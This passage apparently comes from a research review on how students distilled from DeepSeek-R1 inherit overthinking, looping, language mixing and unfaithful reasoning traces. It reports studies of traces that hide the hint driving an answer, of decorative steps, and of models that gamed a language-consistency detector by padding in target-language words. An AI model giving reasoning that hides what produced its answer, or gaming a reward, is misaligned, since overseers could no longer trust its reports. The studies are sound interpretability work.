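The other three sets look more like partial copying. The student wrote less than R1 on both sets of word problems and somewhat more on the competition problems. Its abstention rate always fell between those of the other two models, although on the competition problems it differed from R1's by only about one question. Distillation may therefore have given the student some of R1's reluctance to abstain. The evidence is indirect because the student started from Qwen2.5-32B, not the instruction-tuned version, which may have learned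 to abstain during its extra training.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o search each trace for the first sign of doubt that the question was solvable. On the GSM8K questions, the student expressed doubt in 83.3% of its traces, on average at about the fourth step, but abstained on only 24.6%. R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of traces, usually by the second step, and abstained on 16.5%. Both models often suspected that a question was unsolvable and kept going anyway, which is overthinking in the strict sense.

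Whether a problem was solvable also affected the student's hesitation more than that of its teacher, R1. On solvable GSM8K problems, the student wrote "wait" 0.4 times per response and R1 wrote it 3.5 times. When a number needed for the solution was missing, the student's count rose to 19.7 and R1's to 14.4.

### Fifty responses from R1

Fan and colleagues call overthinking contagious, based on a small fine-tuning experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas, then tested it on GSM8K problems, some intact and some missing a number needed to solve them. Its responses to both kinds became much longer. It also wrote more when the number was missing than when the problem was solvable, though the lengths had been about the same before training, and it abstained less often.

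The experiment tested the starting model before training, and the habit carried over from formulas to word problems, so the 50 examples evidently taught the student more than how to answer those 50 formulas. But R1 was the only teacher. It abstained on only three of the formulas in the main test, so most of the training responses presumably gave answers to unanswerable questions, and similar responses from any other model might have had the same effect.

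Two further training runs would help identify the cause. One would use the same formulas with responses from a teacher that points out the undefined variable and stops. If that student kept its short responses and still abstained, the likely cause would be the content of R1's responses rather than fine-tuning on formulas. The other would use R1's responses to solvable formulas. Developers normally distil from solvable problems, so this run would show whether overthinking spreads in ordinary practice or only when the training data consists of overthinking.

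### Loops

In the most extreme form of overthinking, a model loops, repeating the same passage until it reaches the token limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. They gave each model the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and sampled 20 responses per problem. The table shows how often the models looped under greedy decoding.

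| Model | Teacher | Responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models looped more than their teacher, and the smaller one looped most. All three are Qwen models, so this comparison is within one family. Pipis and colleagues did not test R1, the cross-family students' teacher, so the size of the gap between them is unknown.

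Loops may explain the student's 12,911 tokens on the undefined formulas, since Fan and colleagues also used greedy decoding. If 71% of its responses matched R1's average of 4,757 tokens and the other 29% looped up to a limit of 32,768, its average would be about 12,900. Loops could also have raised the student's abstention rate. GPT-4o judged only the last two paragraphs, so a response cut off at the limit while expressing doubt might have counted as an abstention.

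A student can loop far more than its teacher because it has learned some steps of the reasoning better than others. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restates a known fact with probability $p$. The correct step varies from problem to problem, with $n$ equally common possibilities, and the student cannot tell which one applies. Let $q_0$ be the probability the student gives to restating the fact and $q_i$ the probability it gives to the $i$th possible step. Its average loss is

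$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to one, and under that constraint the loss is lowest at

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the student restates the fact with probability 30%, exactly as often as the teacher does. It divides the remaining 70% evenly among five possible steps that it cannot tell apart, so each gets 14%. The teacher's most probable choice is to move on, with probability 70%, but the student's is to restate. Under greedy decoding, the student loops because restating the fact returns it to the same point, where it makes the same choice again. Restating is the student's most probable choice whenever $n > (1-p)/p$, which here means three or more possible steps.

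Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small model trained to navigate a diagram. A path led from the start to a junction with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each point and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model kept looping between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.5% of the tests, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. The loops disappeared when the branches were shorter, which made the right one easier to identify.

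The usual remedy for looping is to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. This breaks most loops but does not teach the student the missing step. In a version of the diagram task whose training examples sometimes tried wrong branches, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6. The OpenThinker3 students likewise stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote more than QwQ-32B.

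A student can also loop by repeating a mistake. In another version of the task, the training examples took each branch equally often. The model learned to favor one or two branches slightly. It favored the same ones each time it returned to the junction, so it repeatedly took the same wrong branches.

Real traces offer some support for the account based on hard steps. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on a problem about arranging 12 letters into alphabetical pairs, repeating that each word consists of two letters in order. The researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. The student looped in all five greedy attempts and the teacher in none. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-5 identified a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's.

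On another problem, however, QwQ-32B looped every time it continued from a point where the student had got stuck. The student had already looped several times by then, and its muddled text may have made the teacher loop too. Models also become more certain of the next word as they repeat a passage, which makes a loop harder to leave.

Most models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped 51% of the time on hard problems and 13% on easy ones. But Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, trained on output from OpenAI's o3-mini, looped more on easy problems. It often found the answer and then repeatedly announced that it was about to give it in plain text. The difficulty of the mathematics does not explain this failure to finish.

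### Questions that need several documents

Overthinking also occurs outside mathematics. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's R1, four of its distilled students and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. For example, to explain how the founder of the fashion label Versus died, a model must learn from one text that the founder was Gianni Versace and from another that he was shot. The questions came from three sets, the hardest of which is MuSiQue. Human annotators marked a response as overthinking if it both included details that did not advance the reasoning and went in circles, for instance by checking the same fact more than twice.

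| Model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.3% | 29.3% | 41.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.7% | 12.0% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.3% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 22.7% | 22.1% |

The 7B Qwen student has the highest rate in the table, but its lead over R1 on MuSiQue is small. The MuSiQue percentages are all consistent with a set of 60 questions, which would make the difference five questions. The students' rates fall both above and below R1's, and only the largest student overthought less than R1 on all three sets. This pattern would fit if larger students made fewer errors when imitating their teacher, but one large model is weak evidence.

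The study cannot show how much of this overthinking came from R1, because Yadav and colleagues did not test the starting models, and Claude's rates show that a reasoning model from another company can overthink too. The study's marker also covers irrelevant background, which is as much a sign of verbosity as of overthinking.

The question itself can also trigger overthinking. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that a reasoning model forms a rough guess at the answer as soon as it reads the question, and tends to reflect too much if its later reasoning contradicts that guess. A student could do this whichever model it was distilled from.

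### Directions that steer overthinking

Some researchers have looked for the habit inside the models as a steering vector, a direction they can add to a model's internal activity while it writes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared 100 of R1's traces with 100 answers from GPT-4o to choose which behaviours to steer in R1's students. R1's traces stood out for their many approaches, expressions of doubt and backtracking.

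Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek's 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students with their starting models. They trained a crosscoder, a program that describes the activity of two models with one shared set of 32,768 features. Each feature has a direction in each model, and the relative size of the two directions shows which model uses the feature more. Most features were common to both models, but the students had some of their own, including features for verifying a calculation and for self-reflection, which often accompanied the word "wait".

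When the researchers switched off the features associated with "wait", "alternatively" and similar words, the student's scores for those words fell sharply, while the starting model's barely changed. Adding one direction made the student write at extreme length about "What is 5-1?" and check its answer several times. Adding another had the opposite effect. When asked to continue the sequence 16, 32, 48, the steered student identified the constant difference, added 16 and stopped, while the unsteered student found 64 and went on to discuss multiplication and a general formula.

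These results suggest that distillation created something in the student that produces hesitation, beyond a general tendency to write long responses. However, the steering results rest on a few examples and do not show that the directions are specific to R1. Training on another long-winded teacher might have created similar directions.

### Copying and imperfect imitation

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, varied the teacher while keeping the training questions the same. They paired a reasoning model with a short-answer model built on the same base and blended their weights in six proportions, producing a series of teachers that ranged from long reasoning to brief answers. They did this with three pairs of models and trained three small students on each, using only problems that every teacher in the series had solved correctly. The table shows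 three of the cross-family combinations, tested on MATH-500.

| Student | Reasoning teacher | Tokens, reasoning teacher | Tokens, short-answer teacher | Loops, reasoning teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,969 | 944 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5,095 | 1,765 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5,231 | 1,399 | 50% |

The students copied their teachers' use of "wait", "hmm" and similar expressions of hesitation. When the teachers used these less often, so did the students, with a correlation of at least 0.82 in all nine combinations of student and teacher pair. The same starting model also behaved differently after training on a different teacher, which most studies of overthinking don't test.

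The students did not copy their loops from the reasoning teachers, whose solutions averaged between 2,100 and 3,100 tokens and all reached an answer. The students averaged between 2,800 and 7,000 tokens and looped in 14 to 80% of responses, even though Kim and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of using greedy decoding. One student, asked how many divisors 196 has, was still dividing it by one number after another when it reached the limit of 7,680 tokens. The test problems were probably harder than the training problems, which may account for some of the extra length. OLMo-2-1B, one of the three students, is a partial exception because it trained on some solutions whose endings had been cut off to fit its shorter context.

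The researchers then looked for the weight changes shared by students of the reasoning teachers. Removing these changes cut the average response from 4,820 to 1,075 tokens and raised accuracy from 13.9% to 24.7%, slightly below the 26.9% of the untrained models. Adding them at double strength to students of the short-answer teachers brought the hesitation back, but those students then finished at most 23% of their responses, compared with at least 78% before. The shared changes seem to start the deliberation without supplying a way to end it. In some combinations, however, removing random parts of what the student had learned worked almost as well as removing the shared changes. The students had at most about a billion weights, and larger ones may learn to stop more reliably.

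Copied overthinking should appear in the training traces and rise or fall with the teacher's. An imitation error can be rare or absent in the traces. It should be less common in larger students and on easier steps, and the teacher should usually be able to continue from where the student got stuck. By these criteria, the students' hesitation is copied and most of their looping is an imitation error. R1's student probably copied some of its reluctance to abstain on word problems from R1, while its extra length on the undefined formulas looks more like an imitation error. The multi-hop results could reflect either copying or error.

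An imitation error still depends on the teacher. A student can get stuck restating a fact only if restating is a probable next step, and reasoning traces are full of restatement and checking. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was not trained on such traces, hardly looped, whereas R1's student of the same size looped in 76% of its responses. The student learned to restate from the traces and then got stuck doing it. A teacher that rarely loops provides few examples of how to escape a loop, so distillation on the student's own attempts may be better suited to correcting this error.

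## Language mixing

A reasoning trace can depart from the language of its prompt in three ways. If someone asks the train question in French, the trace might contain a stray foreign word, a change of language midway, or a different language throughout:

- "Le train part à 14 h 10 et le trajet dure 55 minutes, so il arrive à 15 h 05."
- "Le train part à 14 h 10. Wait, let me check. 14:10 plus 55 minutes is 15:05."
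- "The train leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 55 minutes, so it arrives at 15:05."

All three count as language mixing, but they can have different causes, and few measurements capture them all. Assigning one language to each trace misses the stray "so", while counting switches misses the English trace because it never changes language.

### DeepSeek's attempts to remove it

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this happened because the model's pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not depend on language, so switching carried no penalty.

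For R1, DeepSeek first cleaned the starting examples. It discarded R1-Zero traces that mixed languages, and told DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

This is added to the reward for a correct answer, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model could raise its chance of being right from $p$ to $q$ by writing a share $s$ of the trace in another language. Its expected reward would change by

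$$(q - p) - s$$

so switching pays whenever the gain in accuracy exceeds the share switched. Forty English words in a 2,000-word Chinese trace cost 0.02, which a gain of three percentage points would more than repay. Writing the whole trace in English costs 1, which no gain in accuracy can repay. The reward therefore discourages long switches strongly and stray words hardly at all.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. During reinforcement learning, the model's language consistency declined steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

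DeepSeek also filtered mixed-language traces out of the students' data, so the students had few to copy, though some may have slipped through. All the questions in R1's reinforcement learning, and most of those in the students' data, were in Chinese or English. The students therefore saw little long reasoning in any other language. The same is true of R1, and DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in a third language.

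### Asking R1's students for other languages

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told the four Qwen models distilled from R1 which language to think in. The questions came from mathematics and science tests in 11 languages, and a language detector labelled the traces. The table shows the detector's average estimates for the 32B model on AIME problems when the question was in the requested language.

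| Language requested | Language of the traces |
|---|---|
| Russian | Russian 99.8% |
| Bengali | Bengali 98.3%, English 1.7% |
| German | German 96.4%, English 1.7% |
| Thai | Thai 41.7%, Chinese 35.7%, English 16.0% |
| Swahili | English 75.0%, Swahili 25.0% |
| Japanese | Chinese 80.2%, Japanese 8.8% |
| French | English 96.7%, French 3.3% |

When the student did not reason in the requested language, it almost always used English or Chinese. When the question was in English and the instruction asked for Japanese, 89.3% of the reasoning was still in Chinese, so the characters that Japanese questions share with Chinese do not by themselves explain the Chinese traces. The full-size R1 also reasoned in English when asked for French.

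The researchers then began each trace with a statement, in the requested language, that the model would think in that language. The figures are averages over all the languages on AIME.

| Student | Match: instruction only | Match: opening sentence added | Accuracy: instruction only | Accuracy: opening sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49.0% | 86.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| 7B | 48.5% | 90.7% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
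| 14B | 40.9% | 95.9% | 27.2% | 14.4% |
| 32B | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |

One sentence was enough to change the language of most traces, so the students could write in these languages, but they reasoned less well in them. The effect on accuracy depended on how difficult the problems were. On school-level word problems, the 32B student's accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

Qi and colleagues also tested two Skywork-OR1 models, which Skywork made by further training R1's 7B and 32B Qwen students with reinforcement learning. The Skywork models were more accurate than those students on AIME, at 31.2% and 44.8%, but matched the requested language less often, at 27.6% and 32.9%. This fits DeepSeek's finding that language consistency declines during reinforcement learning unless the training rewards it.

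### The 15-language study

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the first systematic study of the habit, found that language, difficulty and subject all affected how much the models mixed languages. It covered 15 languages, seven levels of difficulty and 18 subjects, and the models included R1's Qwen students, QwQ-32B and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. The study varied difficulty with puzzles about two to eight people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. On the Arabic versions, the accuracy of R1's 32B Qwen student fell from 45% with two people to 25% with eight.

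The researchers also restricted a model's output tokens so that its whole trace had to be in either Latin script, used for English, or Han script, used for Chinese. Accuracy rose notably. This is consistent with the losses Qi and colleagues measured, since their opening sentence often led the student models to write in languages other than English and Chinese.

The researchers also decoded the models' internal activity into tokens, and the mix of scripts in those tokens closely matched the mix in the traces. A switch into English therefore seems to reflect how the model is already processing the problem.

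Neither result shows where the preference came from. A Qwen student could process problems in English and Chinese because its pretraining text contained a lot of both, or because R1's traces taught it to reason in them. Decoding the starting model's activity on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations, if that model can attempt the questions.

### Copying or pretraining

Comparing Qwen and Llama students can help separate these explanations because DeepSeek trained both on the same traces. Alibaba trained Qwen on a great deal of Chinese, whereas Meta does not list Chinese among the languages Llama 3.1 supports. Suppose both students are asked to think in Japanese. If both drift into Chinese, R1's traces are the likelier cause. If the Qwen student drifts into Chinese but the Llama student drifts into English, the difference probably comes from pretraining. Drift into English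 by itself is weak evidence for either explanation, because both families are strongest in English and many of the traces were in English.

Qi and colleagues tested only Qwen-based students, so their results don't settle the question. They do count against one simple version of the pretraining account, in which a student stays in a language if its pretraining data included enough of that language. French is far more common online than Bengali, yet the 32B student stayed in Bengali and switched out of French.

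Qwen models can mix languages without training on R1's traces. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined QwQ-32B-Preview, which predates R1. On MATH-500, the model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English ones. Most switches went from Chinese to English. Some followed a natural bilingual pattern, and in others the model changed language entirely after having difficulty or noticing an error.

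In DeepSeek's test of the consistency reward, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on, even though it was then learning from its own attempts rather than from a teacher. Given this result and the filtering of the traces, copying is unlikely to be the main cause of stray words and changes of language midway.

There is direct evidence that students copy the teacher's reasoning language when whole traces are in a different language from the question. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons in English about Swedish questions, as the teacher. The students came from two other families: Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B and EuroLLM-1.7B, which was built to cover the languages of the European Union. After training on the teacher's traces, they began 97.8% and 97.4% of their traces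 for Swedish questions in English, respectively. The same starting models reasoned in Swedish when trained on the same data with the reasoning rewritten into Swedish.

Only the text of the reasoning differed between the two versions of each student, so the traces determined the language. The rewritten traces also made the students less accurate.

| Student | Traces used in training | Swedish questions | English questions |
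|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Original, in English | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| | Rewritten in Swedish | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | Original, in English | 44.5% | 44.3% |
| | Rewritten in Swedish | 39.0% | 39.4% |

Most of the loss came from the reasoning itself. On Swedish questions, reasoning in English raised LFM2.5's accuracy by 6.3 points over answering directly, while reasoning in Swedish raised it by only 0.5. Without reasoning, the two versions of LFM2.5 were almost equally accurate. The students are small, and larger ones might reason better in Swedish. Rewriting may also have damaged some of the traces.

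The two explanations therefore fit different kinds of mixing. A student learns to reason in its teacher's language if the traces use that language consistently. When the prompt is in a language that the traces hardly cover, the student has few examples to follow and may switch to a language it reasons better in. It could have learned that language from pretraining, the traces, or both.

### Switching on harder problems

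Harder problems can trigger the fallback. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested R1's two smallest Qwen students and several newer models in eight languages. They prompted each model to think and answer in the language of the question. The problems had four difficulty levels, from school mathematics to the hardest olympiad questions. The table shows the 7B student's results on the two easiest levels, the first covering school problems and the second covering high school and university problems.

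| Language | Traces in that language: school | Traces in that language: next level | Accuracy: school | Accuracy: next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |

The student solved a larger share of the harder problems than of the easier ones. Shafique and Marchisio attribute this to the student switching, on the harder problems, to a language in which it reasons better. In Swahili, it failed almost all the school problems while following the instruction, but solved over a third of the harder ones when it no longer followed it.

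The 7B student may have followed the instruction while the reasoning was simple, and switched when a problem called for the kind of long working it had seen mainly in English and Chinese. This is more plausible than the student having simply copied English as its language of thought, since it would then have used English on the easy problems too. The Russian results don't fit this explanation well, because the student still wrote 86.7% of its Russian traces in Russian on the hardest problems, though R1's data contained few Russian questions.

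The Bengali result also differs from that of Qi and colleagues, whose 32B student stayed in Bengali on AIME problems. Student size or prompt wording could explain the difference.

Models from developers other than DeepSeek also switch languages. On the hardest problems, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning wrote fewer than 90% of their traces in the requested language for six of the eight languages, the same number as R1's students. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking was below 90% for five, and it never reasoned in Arabic when asked to, even on school problems. A later Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B, reasoned in Swedish in 95.8% of its traces in the Swedish medical study, so the habit can differ greatly between models from the same developer.

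Mixing rates can also change without any training. When Shafique and Marchisio compressed R1's students by storing their weights less precisely, the 7B student's average consistency fell by 4 to 7 points, depending on the method, and the 1.5B student's rose by 3 to 9. A difference of a few points between a student and another model is therefore weak evidence of inheritance.

### Training a model to keep to one language

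Developers can correct the habit after distillation. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B model distilled from R1 on 100 or 250 further examples in each of Japanese, Thai and Telugu. The model then used the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

Reinforcement learning can control the reasoning language more broadly. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) rewarded some models for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the prompt. When models trained in a single language were tested in languages seen in training, those rewarded for English used it in 90.7% of attempts, and those rewarded for matching the prompt used the training language in 94.9%.

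The number of languages a model trains in affects what it learns from such a reward. Models trained to match prompts in one language did not reliably match prompts in others, where they used the training language in 51% of attempts, the prompt's language in 35% and English in 9%. Models trained in several languages matched the prompt even in new ones. R1's reward covered only Chinese and English, which may be why it did not teach the model to follow a Thai or French prompt. The method also needs a model that already reasons in the target language sometimes, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model produces.

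Estimates vary of how much accuracy models lose when they reason in the prompt's language instead of English. *GRPO Beyond English* found a smaller average gap than earlier work, though English kept a large advantage for some combinations of model and language. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gave a reward of 1 when the response matched the language of the prompt and 0 otherwise. Language consistency improved in most languages, but accuracy fell, especially in languages with little training text. A simpler method, starting the trace with a word such as "D'accord" for French or "Sawa" for Swahili, lost only a little accuracy.

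Trace quality seems to account for much of the loss of accuracy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gave R1's Qwen students questions in one language with traces from another. Traces from languages with plenty of training text could improve answers to questions in languages with little, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy. The students could evidently use good reasoning about a question in a weaker language, even when they could not write such reasoning in that language.

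Language mixing is not always harmful. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed more than 80,000 traces from models fine-tuned in 120 different ways. Correct answers were associated with reasoning mostly in English and with switches that preserved the meaning, while wrong answers were associated with very frequent switching. Frequent switching may be a symptom of difficulty as well as a cause of errors, since QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language when it got stuck.

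A model can also earn a consistency reward without changing how it reasons. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models that were rewarded using a detector that gave each response a single label. The models kept reasoning largely in Chinese and English and added enough words of the target language to pass. DeepSeek's reward would be harder to satisfy this way because it counts every word.

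Examining a model's internal activity is a stricter check. *LANG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning guided by hints to train models to reason in the language of the question. It also decodes the activity of a trained model's intermediate layers and finds that language there too, so the training apparently did more than teach the model to translate English reasoning at the last moment.

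## Unfaithful reasoning

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Whether the reasoning is correct, and whether the answer follows from it, are separate matters. In the train question, where the right answer is 14:10 plus 55 minutes, or 15:05, a model's trace could fail in three ways:

- It is incorrect if the model misreads 55 minutes as 65, writes out that sum and answers 15:15. The trace is still faithful, because the mistake in it is where the answer came from.
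- It is inconsistent with the answer if the trace arrives at 15:05 and the model then answers 15:15.
- It is unfaithful if the prompt contains a stray note giving the answer as 15:05, and the model takes the time from the note but writes out an addition that never mentions it.

A reader can catch a wrong sum or a mismatched answer, but researchers have to experiment on the model to detect an unfaithful trace.

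### Planting a hint or altering the trace

In the hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. When the model switches to C, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. If the trace gives only other reasons for C, it omits something that changed the answer.

The test covers only influences that researchers plant, so a model could pass it and still omit others. The test can also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's view might lead a model to look harder for evidence for C, find some, and choose C because of it. The trace would then report the evidence accurately and omit only what prompted the search. Scoring is uncertain too, because a trace can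 mention the professor without relying on the professor's view.

In the other test, researchers cut the trace short and ask for an answer at once, or change something in it and see whether the answer changes. If a model still answers 15:05 after someone changes the 15:00 in "14:10 plus 50 minutes is 15:00" to 15:20, it probably did not get its answer from that line.

If altering a trace changes the answer, the trace affected the answer, but it may not be a full account of the model's reasoning. A model could follow its trace to option C every time and never mention the professor. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since the model may have noticed the error and corrected it, or another line of the trace may contain the same information. Some researchers object, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *From Reasoning to Answer*, that altering a trace mainly tests whether a model is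 consistent with its own text.

### Students that need their traces

R1 sometimes settles on an answer long before its trace states it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to predict the updated R1's final answer from part of its trace. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of the final answer from the start, yet the trace went through all four options three times. Such cases were common on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the probe's accuracy rose gradually, about as fast as the trace revealed the answer.

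In August 2025, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues published evidence, in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, against the possibility that a student inherits empty reasoning, copying the look of deliberation from R1 while settling its answers before it writes. They tested three of R1's students, three instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families, and two models trained with full reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, analytical reasoning and graduate-level science. The researchers asked each model for an answer before it wrote a trace and again after every step.

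The students' final answers differed from their first answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the fully trained reasoning models. The table gives accuracy on two of the tests, CommonsenseQA and GPQA.

| Model | Common sense: no trace | Common sense: trace | Science: no trace | Science: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82% | 80% | 29% | 31% |
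| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20% | 66% | 23% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% | 74% | 30% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20% | 71% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87% | 86% | 36% | 47% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19% | 86% | 38% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 87% | 40% | 64% |

Stopping the students early reduced their accuracy on common sense questions to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Stopping them would have made little difference if they had settled their answers in advance.

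The 65% partly reflects how bad the first answers were. A random guess among five options differs from the final answer 80% of the time, whatever reasoning comes between them. The 32B student shares its pretrained weights with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 87% without a trace, so the student probably had the knowledge but could not produce it immediately. Most of its training examples put a long trace before the answer, so a request for an immediate answer may have been unfamiliar. On one reading comprehension test, the student scored 86% with or without a trace.

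Probes avoid this problem because the model does not have to write an answer. When Boppana and colleagues applied them to R1's Qwen students, the probes increasingly outperformed forced answers as the trace went on, so forced answers understate what a student has worked out. But the probes detected the answer later in the students than in R1. For the 7B, 14B and 32B students, probe accuracy stayed flat for much of the trace and rose towards the end. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to size, saying that a small model knows fewer answers outright and has to work out more of them.

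Two methods therefore provide evidence that the students depend on their traces, at least on some questions, but not that every step contributes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a student's confidence in its final answer often jumped at the last step, and took this as a sign that the student needed the whole trace. The jump could also have occurred because the last step stated the answer and the student copied it.

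### Attention and interventions in R1's students

In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft studied how reasoning traces affect answers in R1's 8B Llama student and its 7B and 1.5B Qwen students. They first suppressed the reasoning by supplying a trace stating that it was finished. On MATH-500, reasoning raised the students' accuracy by about 10% and R1's by about 5%. Like the probe results, this suggests that the students rely on their traces more than their teacher does, though R1 is also far larger.

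The researchers then measured attention as the models wrote their answers. The answers drew substantially on the trace, and some attention heads in the middle layers attended to successive parts of it as the answer progressed. This progression often ended at "wait" or "alternatively", where a trace tends to turn from a solution to a check. Such words may therefore help the student find the end of a solution, whether or not they express doubt.

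Attention also helped explain a mistake by the 1.5B student, which had to simplify an expression to the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The right answer was $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the student wrote "C is 0" and dropped the constant. As it wrote this, one attention head attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored. The student had apparently confused the constant with the $r^3$ term.

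Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the model directly, because strong attention does not prove that a model uses what it attends to. They wrote pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6. They then copied the model's internal activity at the word that gave the answer in one trace to the same place in the other. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the answer flipped), the effect in their main example reached about 0.5. It faded in later layers, where changes to the answer's own tokens began to matter instead, which suggests that information passes from trace to answer in the middle layers.

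The altered word was in a closing phrase that stated the trace's conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that a student takes its answer from that conclusion, but it does not show that the earlier steps led to the conclusion.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in them. Let $P_{c,s}$ be the model's confidence in its original final answer, where $c$ is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if altered, and $s$ is the same for the step under test. The step's score is

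$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|P_{1,1} - P_{1,0}| + |P_{0,1} - P_{0,0}|\right)$$

One step in the pen problem finds that the order comes to exactly £8. If altering this step lowers confidence in the answer from 0.95 to 0.35 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not, its score is the average of the two drops, $(0.60 + 0.40)/2 = 0.50$. The second comparison is meant to detect steps that look unnecessary only because earlier steps already contain the same information.

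On AIME problems, a few of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning steps had most of the influence. The average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On a set of mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of steps for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6. Zhao and colleagues did not report on R1. Since other models also write many decorative steps, a high share of them in a student is weak evidence that it copied them from R1.

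### Do students disclose hints?

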